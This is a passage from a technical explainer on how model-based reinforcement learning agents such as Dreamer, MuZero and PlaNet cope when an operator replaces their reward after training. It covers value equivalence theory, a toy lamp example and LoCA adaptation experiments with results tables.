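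The retraining takes many rounds because the value function learns mostly from its own estimates. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 333. In a 15-step simulation, the predicted rewards supply only about 10.5 of that total and the value function supplies the rest. If the old value function is wrong by the same amount in every state and the policy stays fixed, each perfect fit to its new targets shrinks the error by only about 3%, so halving the error takes about 22 fits.

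An operator should probably also start with a fresh policy. In the nine-cell corridor, suppose the old policy always moves left, apart from the 1% of random choice that DreamerV3 builds into every policy. From cell 4, it has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the new goal in cell 8 before it enters cell 0, so simulated trajectories from cell 4 almost never contain the new reward. A policy that moves at random from there reaches cell 8 within 15 steps about 30% of the time. The old policy could still recover, because some trajectories start from recorded states nearer the goal and the bonus for randomness slowly makes its choices more random, but this would waste computation.

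In DreamerV3, unlike the 2019 version, the old reward can also affect the value function through the replay buffer. The value function learns from simulated sequences with a weight of 1 and from recorded sequences with a weight of 0.3, and for the recorded ones it uses the rewards stored in the buffer. If the operator installs a new reward head but doesn't update the stored rewards, the value function will keep learning the old task alongside the new one. To prevent this, the operator has to relabel the buffer or turn off the value function's training on recorded sequences.

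The buffer also limits retraining because every simulated trajectory starts from a recorded state. DreamerV3's buffer holds 5 million steps, enough for a whole run on a robot task. The Minecraft run lasted 100 million steps, so by the end the buffer held only the last 5% of the agent's experience. The early, more random behaviour was gone, so retraining for a new task would rely on data as narrow as that from Sekar and colleagues' forward-running cheetah. DreamerV2 also adapted poorly to a reward that changed during training.

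Research on agents that learn several tasks in a row also suggests that the policy is the part most closely tied to the task. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that when such an agent never clears its replay buffer, replaying old data protects the world model, but the policy still loses its earlier skills. The paper's remedy is to retrain the policy on the old tasks inside the world model. A new reward requires the same kind of retraining, except that the agent has not met the reward before.

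### How far the latent state depends on the reward

A new policy can only respond to what the latent state contains. Dreamer's reward head is part of the world model and trains together with it, so the head's prediction errors also shape the latent state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* is therefore only roughly right in describing the world model as task-agnostic and the policy and value function as task-specific.

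Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of training the 2019 agent's latent state: reconstructing the images, predicting only the rewards, and a *contrastive* method that trains the latent state to identify which image it came from. Reconstruction did best on most tasks, the contrastive method solved about half of them, and reward prediction alone was not enough. They thought rewards could be enough in principle, given a large and varied dataset, but that a limited dataset with rare rewards teaches the model too little.

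The DreamerV3 paper tested the question more directly on 14 tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained one version in which errors in predicting reward and value could not change the latent state, and another in which errors in reconstructing the input could not. They found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction, though the reward and value signals improved it further on some tasks. Because they published learning curves without a table of scores, it is clearer which signal matters more than how large the difference is.

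On most of the 14 tasks, a latent state that learned nothing from the reward was still good enough for a policy to learn from. An operator who expects to change the goal later could therefore train the latent state without reward and value signals from the start, and would lose some performance on a minority of tasks.

But the experiment did not involve a new reward. Each agent trained and tested on the same task and collected its data by pursuing that task, so even the version without reward signals had a buffer full of relevant states. On the tasks where reward signals helped, reconstruction alone probably missed something that mattered to the reward. As with small objects in PlaNet, a new reward would get no such help unless the operator also retrains the encoder.

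Reconstruction does not guarantee that such details survive. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, notes that the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through the latent state. But another part of the loss works against this by favoring latent states that are easy to predict. According to the DreamerV3 paper, giving this part a high weight removes details that don't matter for control in complex 3D scenes, while the weight has to be low in games where individual pixels may matter. Which details matter depends on the reward, though, and the designers can only judge this for the tasks they know about.

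Some improvements to Dreamer would make its latent state less suitable for new rewards. *HarmonyDream* found that Dreamer's default training uses data inefficiently, and rebalances the losses so that neither the observation loss nor the reward loss dominates. In 2026, Zenke Lab's *New paper* announced Dreamer-CDP, which drops pixel reconstruction because it can make an agent focus on visual details that are irrelevant to the task. Earlier versions without reconstruction had consistently done worse on difficult benchmarks.

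### Dreamer 4: the reward comes after the model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which first trains its world model without any reward. Earlier Dreamer agents learned the world model, reward head, value function and policy at the same time, while they collected data. Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings and never plays the game during training. The recordings were made by paid contractors and include the video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events such as crafting an item.

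| Phase | What trains | Data | Use of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. World model | a video compressor (400 million parameters), then a dynamics model (1.6 billion) | the recorded video and actions | none |
| 2. Agent | a reward head and a policy that imitates the players, while the dynamics model continues to train | half recordings drawn at random, half sequences in which a player completes one of 20 tasks | rewards computed from the event log |
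| 3. Imagination | the policy and a new value function, with the dynamics model frozen | trajectories simulated from recorded starting points | the reward head scores the simulated steps |

Most of what the world model learns does not require action labels. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of image accuracy, its predictions reached 85% and 100% of the level of a model trained with every action.

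The design also lets the current task affect the model's predictions only through the actions the policy chooses. Phase 2 adds an input to the dynamics model at each time step, which carries the task and feeds the reward head and policy. This input can read everything else in the model, but nothing else can read it. The separation is not complete, because phase 2 continues to adjust the dynamics model's weights using the reward and imitation losses as well as the video loss. The 20 tasks may therefore leave some trace in the weights, although the video loss is there to preserve what the model learned before.

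Each task is simple, such as mining a log, crafting a stick or opening a furnace, and gives a reward of 1 when the matching event occurs. A code with 20 positions, one for each task, specifies which reward applies. To have the agent collect a diamond, the researchers take it through a fixed list of 25 instructions, starting with mining 10 logs and ending with mining diamonds for the rest of the hour, and change the code as it completes each step. The agent's goal changes many times during an episode without retraining.

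The success rates below, in percent, are from 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. All three agents start from the pretrained world model.

| Item | Imitation, no task code | Imitation, with task code | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Most of the gain on the easier items comes from giving the agent a task code and the list of instructions. Imagination training helps most on the last items, where the agent has to complete many steps in a row and its policy has to do better than the players it imitated.

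### Adding a twenty-first task

Dreamer 4 is good evidence that designers can add rewards to a world model that was trained without them. It is weaker evidence that they can replace those rewards later, because Hafner and colleagues chose all 20 tasks before phase 2 and did not report adding or changing a reward afterwards. The 2026 variants of Dreamer described above do not provide stronger evidence that rewards can be replaced.

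In principle, a twenty-first task would require little new training. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, a small independent reproduction that learned a single robot task, stores the policy and value function from phase 3 in a 7-megabyte file and the rest of the agent, including the reward head, in a 507-megabyte file. In TD-MPC2, by contrast, about 81% of the parameters are tied to the old reward.

The operator would face several obstacles. The task code has no position for a new task, although the researchers say they could easily have used text descriptions instead. The new reward head would need labelled examples of success, and the event log can supply them only for events that the game records. Many Minecraft goals also depend on what the player is carrying, which is where the world model is weakest, because its simulated inventory is sometimes unclear or changes over time. A policy trained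 in imagination could then earn reward for items that appear in the simulated inventory by mistake.

The policy from phase 2 would also limit the agent on a new task. During phase 3, Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of the phase 2 policy, which imitates the players. The penalty protects the agent from the world model's errors by keeping its behaviour within what people did in the training data. But if the players never attempted the new task, the frozen copy has learned no useful behaviour for it, and the penalty pulls the agent toward what the players did instead. Weakening the penalty would expose the agent to the model's errors, as weakening the uncertainty penalty would in TD-MPC2.

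## MuZero: a model that predicts only reward, value and policy

Dreamer's image decoder keeps information in the latent state whether or not the reward depends on it. MuZero has no decoder, and its loss requires the world model to predict only the reward, the value and the policy. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules. MuZero set a new record on Atari and matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that searches with a perfect simulator of the game, at the three board games.

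MuZero is probably the hardest of these agents to give a new reward, because its dynamics model is trained only on targets determined by the old reward.

### Three functions and one loss

MuZero consists of three networks, which train together:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,\,v^k=f(s^k)$$

The representation function h turns past observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and actions) into a latent state. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward r and the next latent state. The prediction function f returns a policy p, which gives every action a probability, and a value v. The superscript k counts simulated steps.

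In training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence, encodes the observations up to its first step, and runs g for five steps on the actions that the agent actually took. The loss compares the outputs at each step with three targets:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here u is the reward that the agent received, π records how often the agent's search tried each action, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The value target z adds up the next n rewards and the search's own value estimate, ν, for the state after them:

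$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

All three targets depend on the old reward. The reward target is the reward itself, the value target z is a sum of rewards, and the policy target π reflects which actions the search preferred because they led to reward. No loss term compares the latent state with a target, so the dynamics function g may produce any codes that yield the correct three outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that the model is correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

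A low loss does not guarantee a correct model even for the old reward. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of this family, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and they proposed corrections. They also found that a deterministic model like MuZero's can be enough to predict accurate values, although a calibrated model that represents chance still has an advantage.

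### How the search chooses an action

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current latent state and moves down the tree. At every node it takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Q is the average return of the earlier simulations that took action a from s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N counts those simulations. P is the policy prior, the probability that f assigns to the action. With the published constants, 1.25 and 19,652, the last bracket stays between 1.25 and 1.29 in a search of normal size. An action that the search has rarely tried gets a bonus proportional to its prior.

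When a simulation reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, g computes its reward and next latent state, and f computes the policy and value for that state. The search then adds the rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and averages the total into Q for every action on the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

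The old reward affects the search through the rewards from g, the values at the ends of the paths, the prior, and the latent states at every node. As in TD-MPC2, replacing only the predicted rewards has little effect. In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward comes with the last move, so in most positions every simulated reward is 0 and the learned values determine Q. If an operator installed a reward for losing at chess and changed nothing else, MuZero would keep playing to win until its search could reach the end of the game.

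The prior can keep the search from ever trying a good action. Suppose the old policy gives one action a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and that under the new reward the first is worthless and the second is right. Both start with a Q of 0. If the search begins with the first action, it tries that action 99 times before trying the second, so a search of 50 simulations never tries the second. If the first action has a rescaled return of 0.5 instead of 0, the search needs about 1,600 simulations to try the second, twice as many as MuZero runs in Go.

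Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied a related problem in AlphaZero, whose policy and value network was trained before the environment changed. Simple modifications to the standard method improved performance considerably, even with few simulations. But AlphaZero searches with an accurate simulator, and Tamassia and Böhmer changed the environment rather than the reward.

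MuZero also has a version of Dreamer's training in imagination, a variant called Reanalyze, in which the agent reruns the search on old recorded sequences with its latest networks and trains on the new results. An operator could use Reanalyze for a new goal after relabelling the recorded rewards, though Schrittwieser and colleagues did not try this.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of why a model as narrow as MuZero's can plan well. An agent has limited capacity, they argue, and should spend it on whatever its planner will use. Their definition rests on the Bellman update, the basic step by which a value function improves:

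$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

The action a comes from policy π, and s′ is the state that follows. TD-MPC2's value functions learn from a target of the same form, but here v can be any function that gives each state a number. A model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and every function in those sets, even if its other predictions are wrong.

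Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on two small grid-like games and on balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' complexity and compared models trained for value equivalence with models fitted to the observed transitions. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits.

The main theorem concerns what happens as the two sets grow. Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the admissible class. When the states and actions are finite and the reward is known, the rate is easy to see. A model has to specify, for each state, the probability of every next state under every action, which is |S| × |A| numbers. Each pair of one policy and one function gives a linear equation that those numbers must satisfy. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the dimension of the class, roughly the number of choices still open,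 is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

This reaches zero when there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. Then only the true model is left, or no model if the agent's network cannot represent the true one.

The paper also shows that if a model gives the correct update for several functions, it gives the correct update for any weighted sum of them. So when an operator supplies a new reward, the old dynamics are still good enough if every value function that arises in planning for that reward is a weighted sum of functions from the old training. Otherwise the theory gives no guarantee for the new reward.

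Among the five algorithms Grimm and colleagues compare, only MuZero trains its model with both many policies and many functions, because it predicts a probability for each value bin and each action as well as a single number. They suggest this may explain its stronger results. However, all of those functions come from the same reward, so having many of them is little evidence that the model would work for a different reward.

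### A lamp that the old reward ignores

In a small example, an agent occupies one of four positions in a row and a lamp is either on or off, so the environment has eight states. The agent can step left, step right, or press a switch that toggles the lamp. Pressing the switch or stepping into a wall leaves the agent in place. The old reward is 1 for every step that ends in position 4, regardless of the lamp, and the discount factor is 0.9.

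A model with four latent states, one per position, is enough for this reward. Under the policy that always steps right, positions 1 to 4 have the values 8.1, 9, 10 and 10, whether the lamp is on or off. If the agent presses the switch in position 2, it earns nothing and stays there, so the correct update is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which the four-state model also gives. The model's updates are correct for every action and every function that depends only on position, and a planner that uses it will find the best route to position 4.

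Now the operator sets a new reward of 1 for every step that ends with the lamp lit. The stored observations show the lamp, so the operator can relabel them and fit a new reward head. But the head receives only the position. If the lamp is lit in half of the records for each position and action, the head learns to predict 0.5 everywhere, and all plans of the same length get the same score. Training a new value function and policy in this model doesn't help, because the model's state doesn't include whether the lamp is on, and the switch has no effect in the model.

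Adding a function L that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off to the test set would have exposed the fault. When the agent presses the switch in position 2, the true update of L is 0.9 if the lamp was off and 0 if it was on. The model has one code for both situations, so it gives the same update for both and must be wrong in at least one.

Grimm and colleagues define equivalence over the environment's own states, so in their terms the faulty model keeps all eight states and is wrong only about the lamp. The functions of position determine where the agent goes but leave open the probability that the lamp is on afterwards, which is one number for each state and action, 24 in all. Testing L fixes all 24, so only the true model remains. The theorem's general bound would still allow a class of dimension 72, because it does not use the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative.

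The operator can repair the agent by retraining the encoder and dynamics on the stored observations with the new reward. This requires no new interaction if the agent pressed the switch often enough during its original training, but the old reward never encouraged it to do so.

MuZero's networks can represent far more than four states, and its loss doesn't penalise them for encoding the lamp. Some designs deliberately leave such details unconstrained. *VPFlow* (2026), a planner that learns to reach goals from recorded data, requires a predicted state only to lie on the correct level set of the value function, the set of states that share a value. Position 2 with the lamp on and position 2 with the lamp off share a level set under the old reward, so either would count as a correct prediction. This affects VPFlow less than the example suggests, because its value function takes the goal as an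 input, which should force the model to separate states whose values differ for some goal in training.

A designer can use the theorem in the same way and train on many rewards from the start, since each reward adds value functions that rule out more faulty models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) supports this approach, reporting that training on diverse rewards implicitly encodes the environment's transitions. It also studies how to recover those transitions from only an agent's value estimates, policy and rewards.

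### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

The 2020 definition tests a model on one step at a time, and in the limit it excludes every model but the true one. That is more than planning for a single reward requires. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore weakened the condition. A model is *proper* value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

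$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ in the set}$$

Many models can satisfy this even when the set contains every policy. Any of them is good enough for planning, since a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. In a grid world of four rooms, the researchers sampled one of these models and simulated the best policy in it. The simulated agent moved diagonally many times, which the real environment does not allow, but the errors cancelled out and every policy still had its correct value.

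The guarantee covers only values under the reward the model was trained on, and the model's errors need not cancel under a different reward. A planner pursuing a new goal in the four-rooms model could therefore choose a route that depends on diagonal steps.

In the lamp example, the four-state model meets the proper condition only for policies that ignore the lamp. If a policy steps right when the lamp is on and left when it is off, its return depends on the lamp even under the old reward, so the model cannot predict that return. An optimal policy for the old reward can ignore the lamp, so an agent that trains on its own behaviour may never encounter the problem.

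MuZero's loss constrains the model's values for few policies. Grimm and colleagues (2021) analyse a simplified version of the loss. Assuming that errors in the value function are reasonably smooth, they prove that the expected loss, multiplied by a constant, is at least as large as the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy that collects the data. Reducing the loss to zero would therefore give a model in which that one policy has the correct values. The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy, and leaving out even one can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal policy.

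They tried to narrow this gap by storing past versions of the policy with their value functions and adding a loss for each. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score over 57 Atari games. The past policies all pursued the same reward, so the change widens the set of policies without adding a new goal.

### How accurate the model is away from its own policy

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how closely a trained MuZero model approaches value equivalence. They trained agents with different random seeds in three environments without chance events: 30 on balancing a pole on a cart, 30 on landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave.

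The predictions were nearly perfect for one or two steps. The error grew steadily with the horizon, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) for which the model had trained. This happened even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. By the paper's standard, the models were not value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

The researchers also went through every possible action sequence of a fixed length, 8 steps for the pole task and 4 for Lunar Lander and Breakout, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour becomes less varied as it learns. They also used models from one point in training to evaluate the agent's policies from other points, and found that each model was most accurate for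 the policy from its own point in training. In the pole and Lunar Lander tasks, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the evaluation covered only five steps.

In their last experiment, He and colleagues searched with MuZero's learned model but replaced the learned value function with random simulations to a limited depth. In one condition they also replaced the learned prior with a uniform one, which treats all actions alike. The uniform search worked to some extent on the pole task, though far worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, search improved on the policy alone in the pole and Lunar Lander tasks, but by much less than a search with the true dynamics, and it gave no improvement in Breakout.

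The prior keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is accurate. On the pole task, He et al. found that simulations guided by the learned prior had smaller prediction errors than those guided by the uniform one. They suspect the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent policies and values, and less by helping it find better plans.

He and colleagues kept the original reward, so their test was easier than replacing it would be. The reward predictions still fit the task, and the latent state had been trained to represent whatever that reward depended on. They removed only the value function and the policy prior, which an operator with a new goal would also have to discard. This made the search useless in two of three environments.

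If the old prior doesn't fit the new goal, the operator has the same trade-off as with the penalties in TD-MPC2 and Dreamer 4. With the old prior, the search may never try the right actions, as in the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while a uniform prior exposes the search to the model's largest errors. Training a new prior inside the model doesn't fix those errors, because the new policy would learn from the wrong predictions. Collecting new experience is probably the only reliable solution.

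This evidence is limited. Random simulations are a crude replacement for a value function, and a newly trained one might guide the search better. The agents were also plain MuZero, and He and colleagues warn against extending the result to versions with additional losses.

However, a different training loss may not remove the problem. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the world model learns to predict the next observation in tasks such as finding a non-living thing and moving it into a box. When the researchers froze that model while the policy continued to learn, its predictions became less accurate as the policy changed. Late in training, the agreement rate for its most clear-cut comparisons between candidate actions was 53–64%, compared with 88–93% for a model that kept learning, both from a single random seed.

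### What planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the benefit of MuZero's search comes during training. This suggests that replacing the reward in the search may redirect MuZero less than it would if its abilities were mostly in the search. They switched parts of the search on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated robots. The scores below are medians, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the full agent.

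| Where MuZero uses its full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both | 90.3 |
| For both, and to act after training | 100 |

In a separate test, using search after training added 7.4 percentage points compared with acting directly from the policy. Only Go and Acrobot, one of the robot tasks, benefited strongly. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast. MuZero played well on Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using the policy alone, while in Go it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training.

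So in most of these tasks, a trained MuZero's policy already contains the results of its planning, much as Dreamer's does. Changing the reward only in the search affects the part of the agent that adds least to its performance.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the usual search with one that tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the agent a perfect simulator instead of its learned model. With the simulator, the only learned component was the value function, which was unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. This makes the operator's task harder than He and colleagues' results alone suggest. Improving the dynamics is not enough if the value function is accurate only near the old behaviour, and a new reward would make it wrong there too.

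One of their checks complicates the case against value-equivalent models. They trained a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results was the same. None of their tests involved a new reward, so the tests do not show whether reconstruction would have helped with one.

### Adding losses that do not depend on the reward

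Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this more directly. They added a term computed from observations alone to MuZero's loss and tried three versions of it. One reconstructs the image, one is contrastive (like the method Hafner and colleagues tried in Dreamer), and one predicts the agent's own future latent states.

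Procgen is a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on unseen ones. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Similar agent without a model | 0.36 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with prediction of its own latent states | 0.64 |

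With only 10 training levels the added losses hardly helped, and the gain appeared from 100 levels upward.

Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to see what plain MuZero's latent states contained, without letting it influence the agent. In the game Chaser, the latent state held the character's precise position for the current frame but lost it over five simulated steps. The agent with a reconstruction loss could still predict the position. MuZero's loss therefore failed to preserve information that clearly matters to the reward in a chasing game. A detail that matters only to a future task, like the lamp, is even less likely to be preserved.

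But Procgen changes the levels and keeps the reward largely the same. For new rewards the researchers used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained on 10 or 45 tasks, tested on others straight away, and then continued training on the new tasks for 10 million steps. These are the success rates in percent:

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, after more training |
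|---|---|---|---|
| **10 training tasks** | | | |
| No model | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 |
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 |
| **45 training tasks** | | | |
| No model | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |

MuZero did better than the model-free agent on new tasks before any additional training, but it still failed most of the time. Its zero-shot success was lower after training on 45 tasks than on 10, though the test tasks may also differ in difficulty. Agents trained on other tasks learned the new ones faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues call weak positive transfer. Reconstruction made little difference, and they found no benefit from it over the whole course of the additional training.

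This seems to contradict the lamp example, where a loss on observations would have fixed the model. Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The training data favour the old tasks, and a reconstruction loss cannot teach the model about states that the agent never visited. The model was also still trained with the reward, value and policy losses, which may have led it to emphasise features of the old tasks.

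Their other explanation is that the agent was never given the new reward function. In the zero-shot test it had to act on what its old networks predicted from the images, and in the additional training it had to discover the reward by trial and error, which may have been the bottleneck. An operator who replaces a reward knows the new one and can relabel old experience with it. The low zero-shot scores are therefore better evidence of whether MuZero can guess a new task than of whether its model would support one. To separate these questions, the researchers would have had to give the agent the new reward function and let it plan or retrain inside its existing model. Van Seijen and colleagues did change MuZero's reward directly, and MuZero adapted much less well than their ideal agent would have.

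## Tests in which the reward changes after training

The test in which MuZero fell short is called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Van Seijen and colleagues train an agent, change the reward in one small part of the environment, and measure how soon the agent's behaviour changes everywhere else. They took the idea from neuroscience, where similar experiments test whether a person or a rodent is acting from habit or thinking ahead. PlaNet and DreamerV2 later failed a version of the test too. The reasons for these failures are more useful than the results, because only some of them would disappear if an operator gave the agent its new reward.

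### A small change that redirects the whole policy

The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and the reward is zero everywhere else. In task A, reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2. In task B, T1 earns only 1 and T2 still earns 2. Around T1 lies a zone that the agent can enter but cannot leave. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, starting from anywhere, until its learning settles.
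2. The reward switches to task B without any signal to the agent, and every episode starts inside the zone around T1. The agent can observe that T1 now earns 1, but it sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains on task B, again starting from anywhere.

Although the reward changes at only one point, the best action changes almost everywhere. In each task, the better end state earns twice as much as the other. Van Seijen and colleagues used a grid of 25 by 4 cells and a discount factor of 0.97. Each extra step reduces the discounted reward by 3%, so the agent should walk up to 22 extra steps to reach the better end state. From nearly every cell, it should head for T1 in task A and for T2 in task B.

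During the third phase, the researchers paused training at intervals, started the agent about midway between the end states, and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every test for 10,000 steps and then passes them all has a regret of 10,000. An agent that worked out the consequences of the change during the second phase has a regret of 0.

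These are the results on the grid, in thousands of steps. The middle column gives the regret of an agent that learned task B from scratch.

| Agent | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 7.29 | 0 |
| Full planner, learning ten times more slowly | 78.79 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa (no model) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (no model) | 68.25 | 39.52 |

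The full planner keeps a table of transitions and rewards and recomputes the values of all states at every step, so changing the entry for T1 from 4 to 1 updates the values everywhere. Sarsa and Q-learning learn values directly from experience, so they have to pass through the middle of the grid again before their behaviour there changes. The slow planner took far longer than Sarsa to learn task B from scratch but still adapted perfectly, so how fast an agent learns one task is a poor predictor of how well it will adapt to a new reward.

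### MuZero on Mountain Car

To test MuZero, van Seijen and colleagues adapted Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. T1 is the top of the hill, and T2 is the bottom, with the car almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushes the car to the right, so it cannot turn back.

MuZero's LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps with its best settings and between 2.46 and 6.12 thousand with others, against 7.30 thousand for Sarsa. MuZero was no better than Sarsa overall at learning task B from scratch (12.16 to 20.86 thousand, against 12.55), so its advantage was in adapting. But its LoCA regret was still well above zero, even though the task had only two state variables, position and velocity.

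The result depended heavily on exploration. MuZero's search adds noise to the policy prior at the current state. The regret was about 6 thousand when the share of noise was 0.1 and lowest when it was 0.2. From 0.6 upward, the agent failed to learn the right policy. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference. Because the researchers chose the noise setting by its LoCA regret, the regret of 2.24 thousand is a favourable figure. They also tried PlaNet, but could not score it because it never solved Mountain Car, where an end state can be 80 to 120 steps away.

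### Values and models that belong to the old policy

The 2020 experiments did not establish why MuZero falls short. In 2022, Wan and colleagues looked for the causes with a revised test. They measured the agent's return during the second phase, from starting points across the whole environment, and compared it with the best possible return. The original measure starts only in the third phase, when the agent sees the whole environment again. Any learning algorithm can recover at that point, and a fast recovery may be due to good exploration or a good latent state rather than planning.

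Three simple model-based agents learned task A about equally fast on the grid, now with a 25% chance that each move goes in a random direction. Only one adapted to task B. That agent predicts one step at a time and updates the values of randomly chosen states. The other two failed for different reasons.

One agent updated only the value of the state it was in. During the second phase it stayed in the zone around T1, so every value outside the zone still reflected a reward of 4. This is the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues describe, and they believe it partly explains MuZero's result. When MuZero acts, its search estimates the value of the current state. The agent stores the estimate in the replay buffer and later trains its value function on it. In the second phase MuZero never searches from a state outside the zone, so the stored estimates for those states do not change.

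Relabelling MuZero's replay buffer with a new reward corrects only the recorded rewards in each value target. This is enough for states close to the change, but for states further away, the old stored value estimate supplies the whole target. MuZero's Reanalyze variant should fix this, but van Seijen and colleagues don't report results for it.

The other agent that failed had a model that predicted where the agent would be after two steps, the first a given action and the second chosen by whatever policy the agent was following. Suppose T1 is to the left. By the end of task A the agent nearly always moves left, so the model learns that a step to the right ends in the cell where it started, because the agent then moves left. A planner with this model cannot find a route to T2, because the model's predictions are accurate for the old policy but wrong for any policy that keeps moving right.

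The 2020 paper measured the cost of such models on the grid:

| Steps the model predicts at once | Regret from scratch (thousands) | LoCA regret (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Predicting several steps at once helped the agent learn a single task but ruined its ability to adapt to a new reward. When it predicted five steps at once, the agent gained nothing from its earlier training, and its LoCA regret was more than twice that of Sarsa.

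PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero all take each action as an input to their dynamics models, so none of them has this fault in full. MuZero has a milder version, since He and colleagues found that its predictions are most accurate for the policy that collected its data.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm

PlaNet has no value function or policy that could stay tied to an old task, so it should do well on these tests. Wan and colleagues tested it and DreamerV2 on a version of Reacher, in which a simulated two-joint arm must move its tip onto a target and hold it there. They put two targets in opposite corners, made a one-way zone around one of them, and gave the agents only camera images.

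Some runs got stuck on task A with PlaNet's usual search, so the researchers extended the planning horizon to 50 steps and ran 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences. This took 5 million simulated steps per decision, about 40 times as many as before. Weak search is therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

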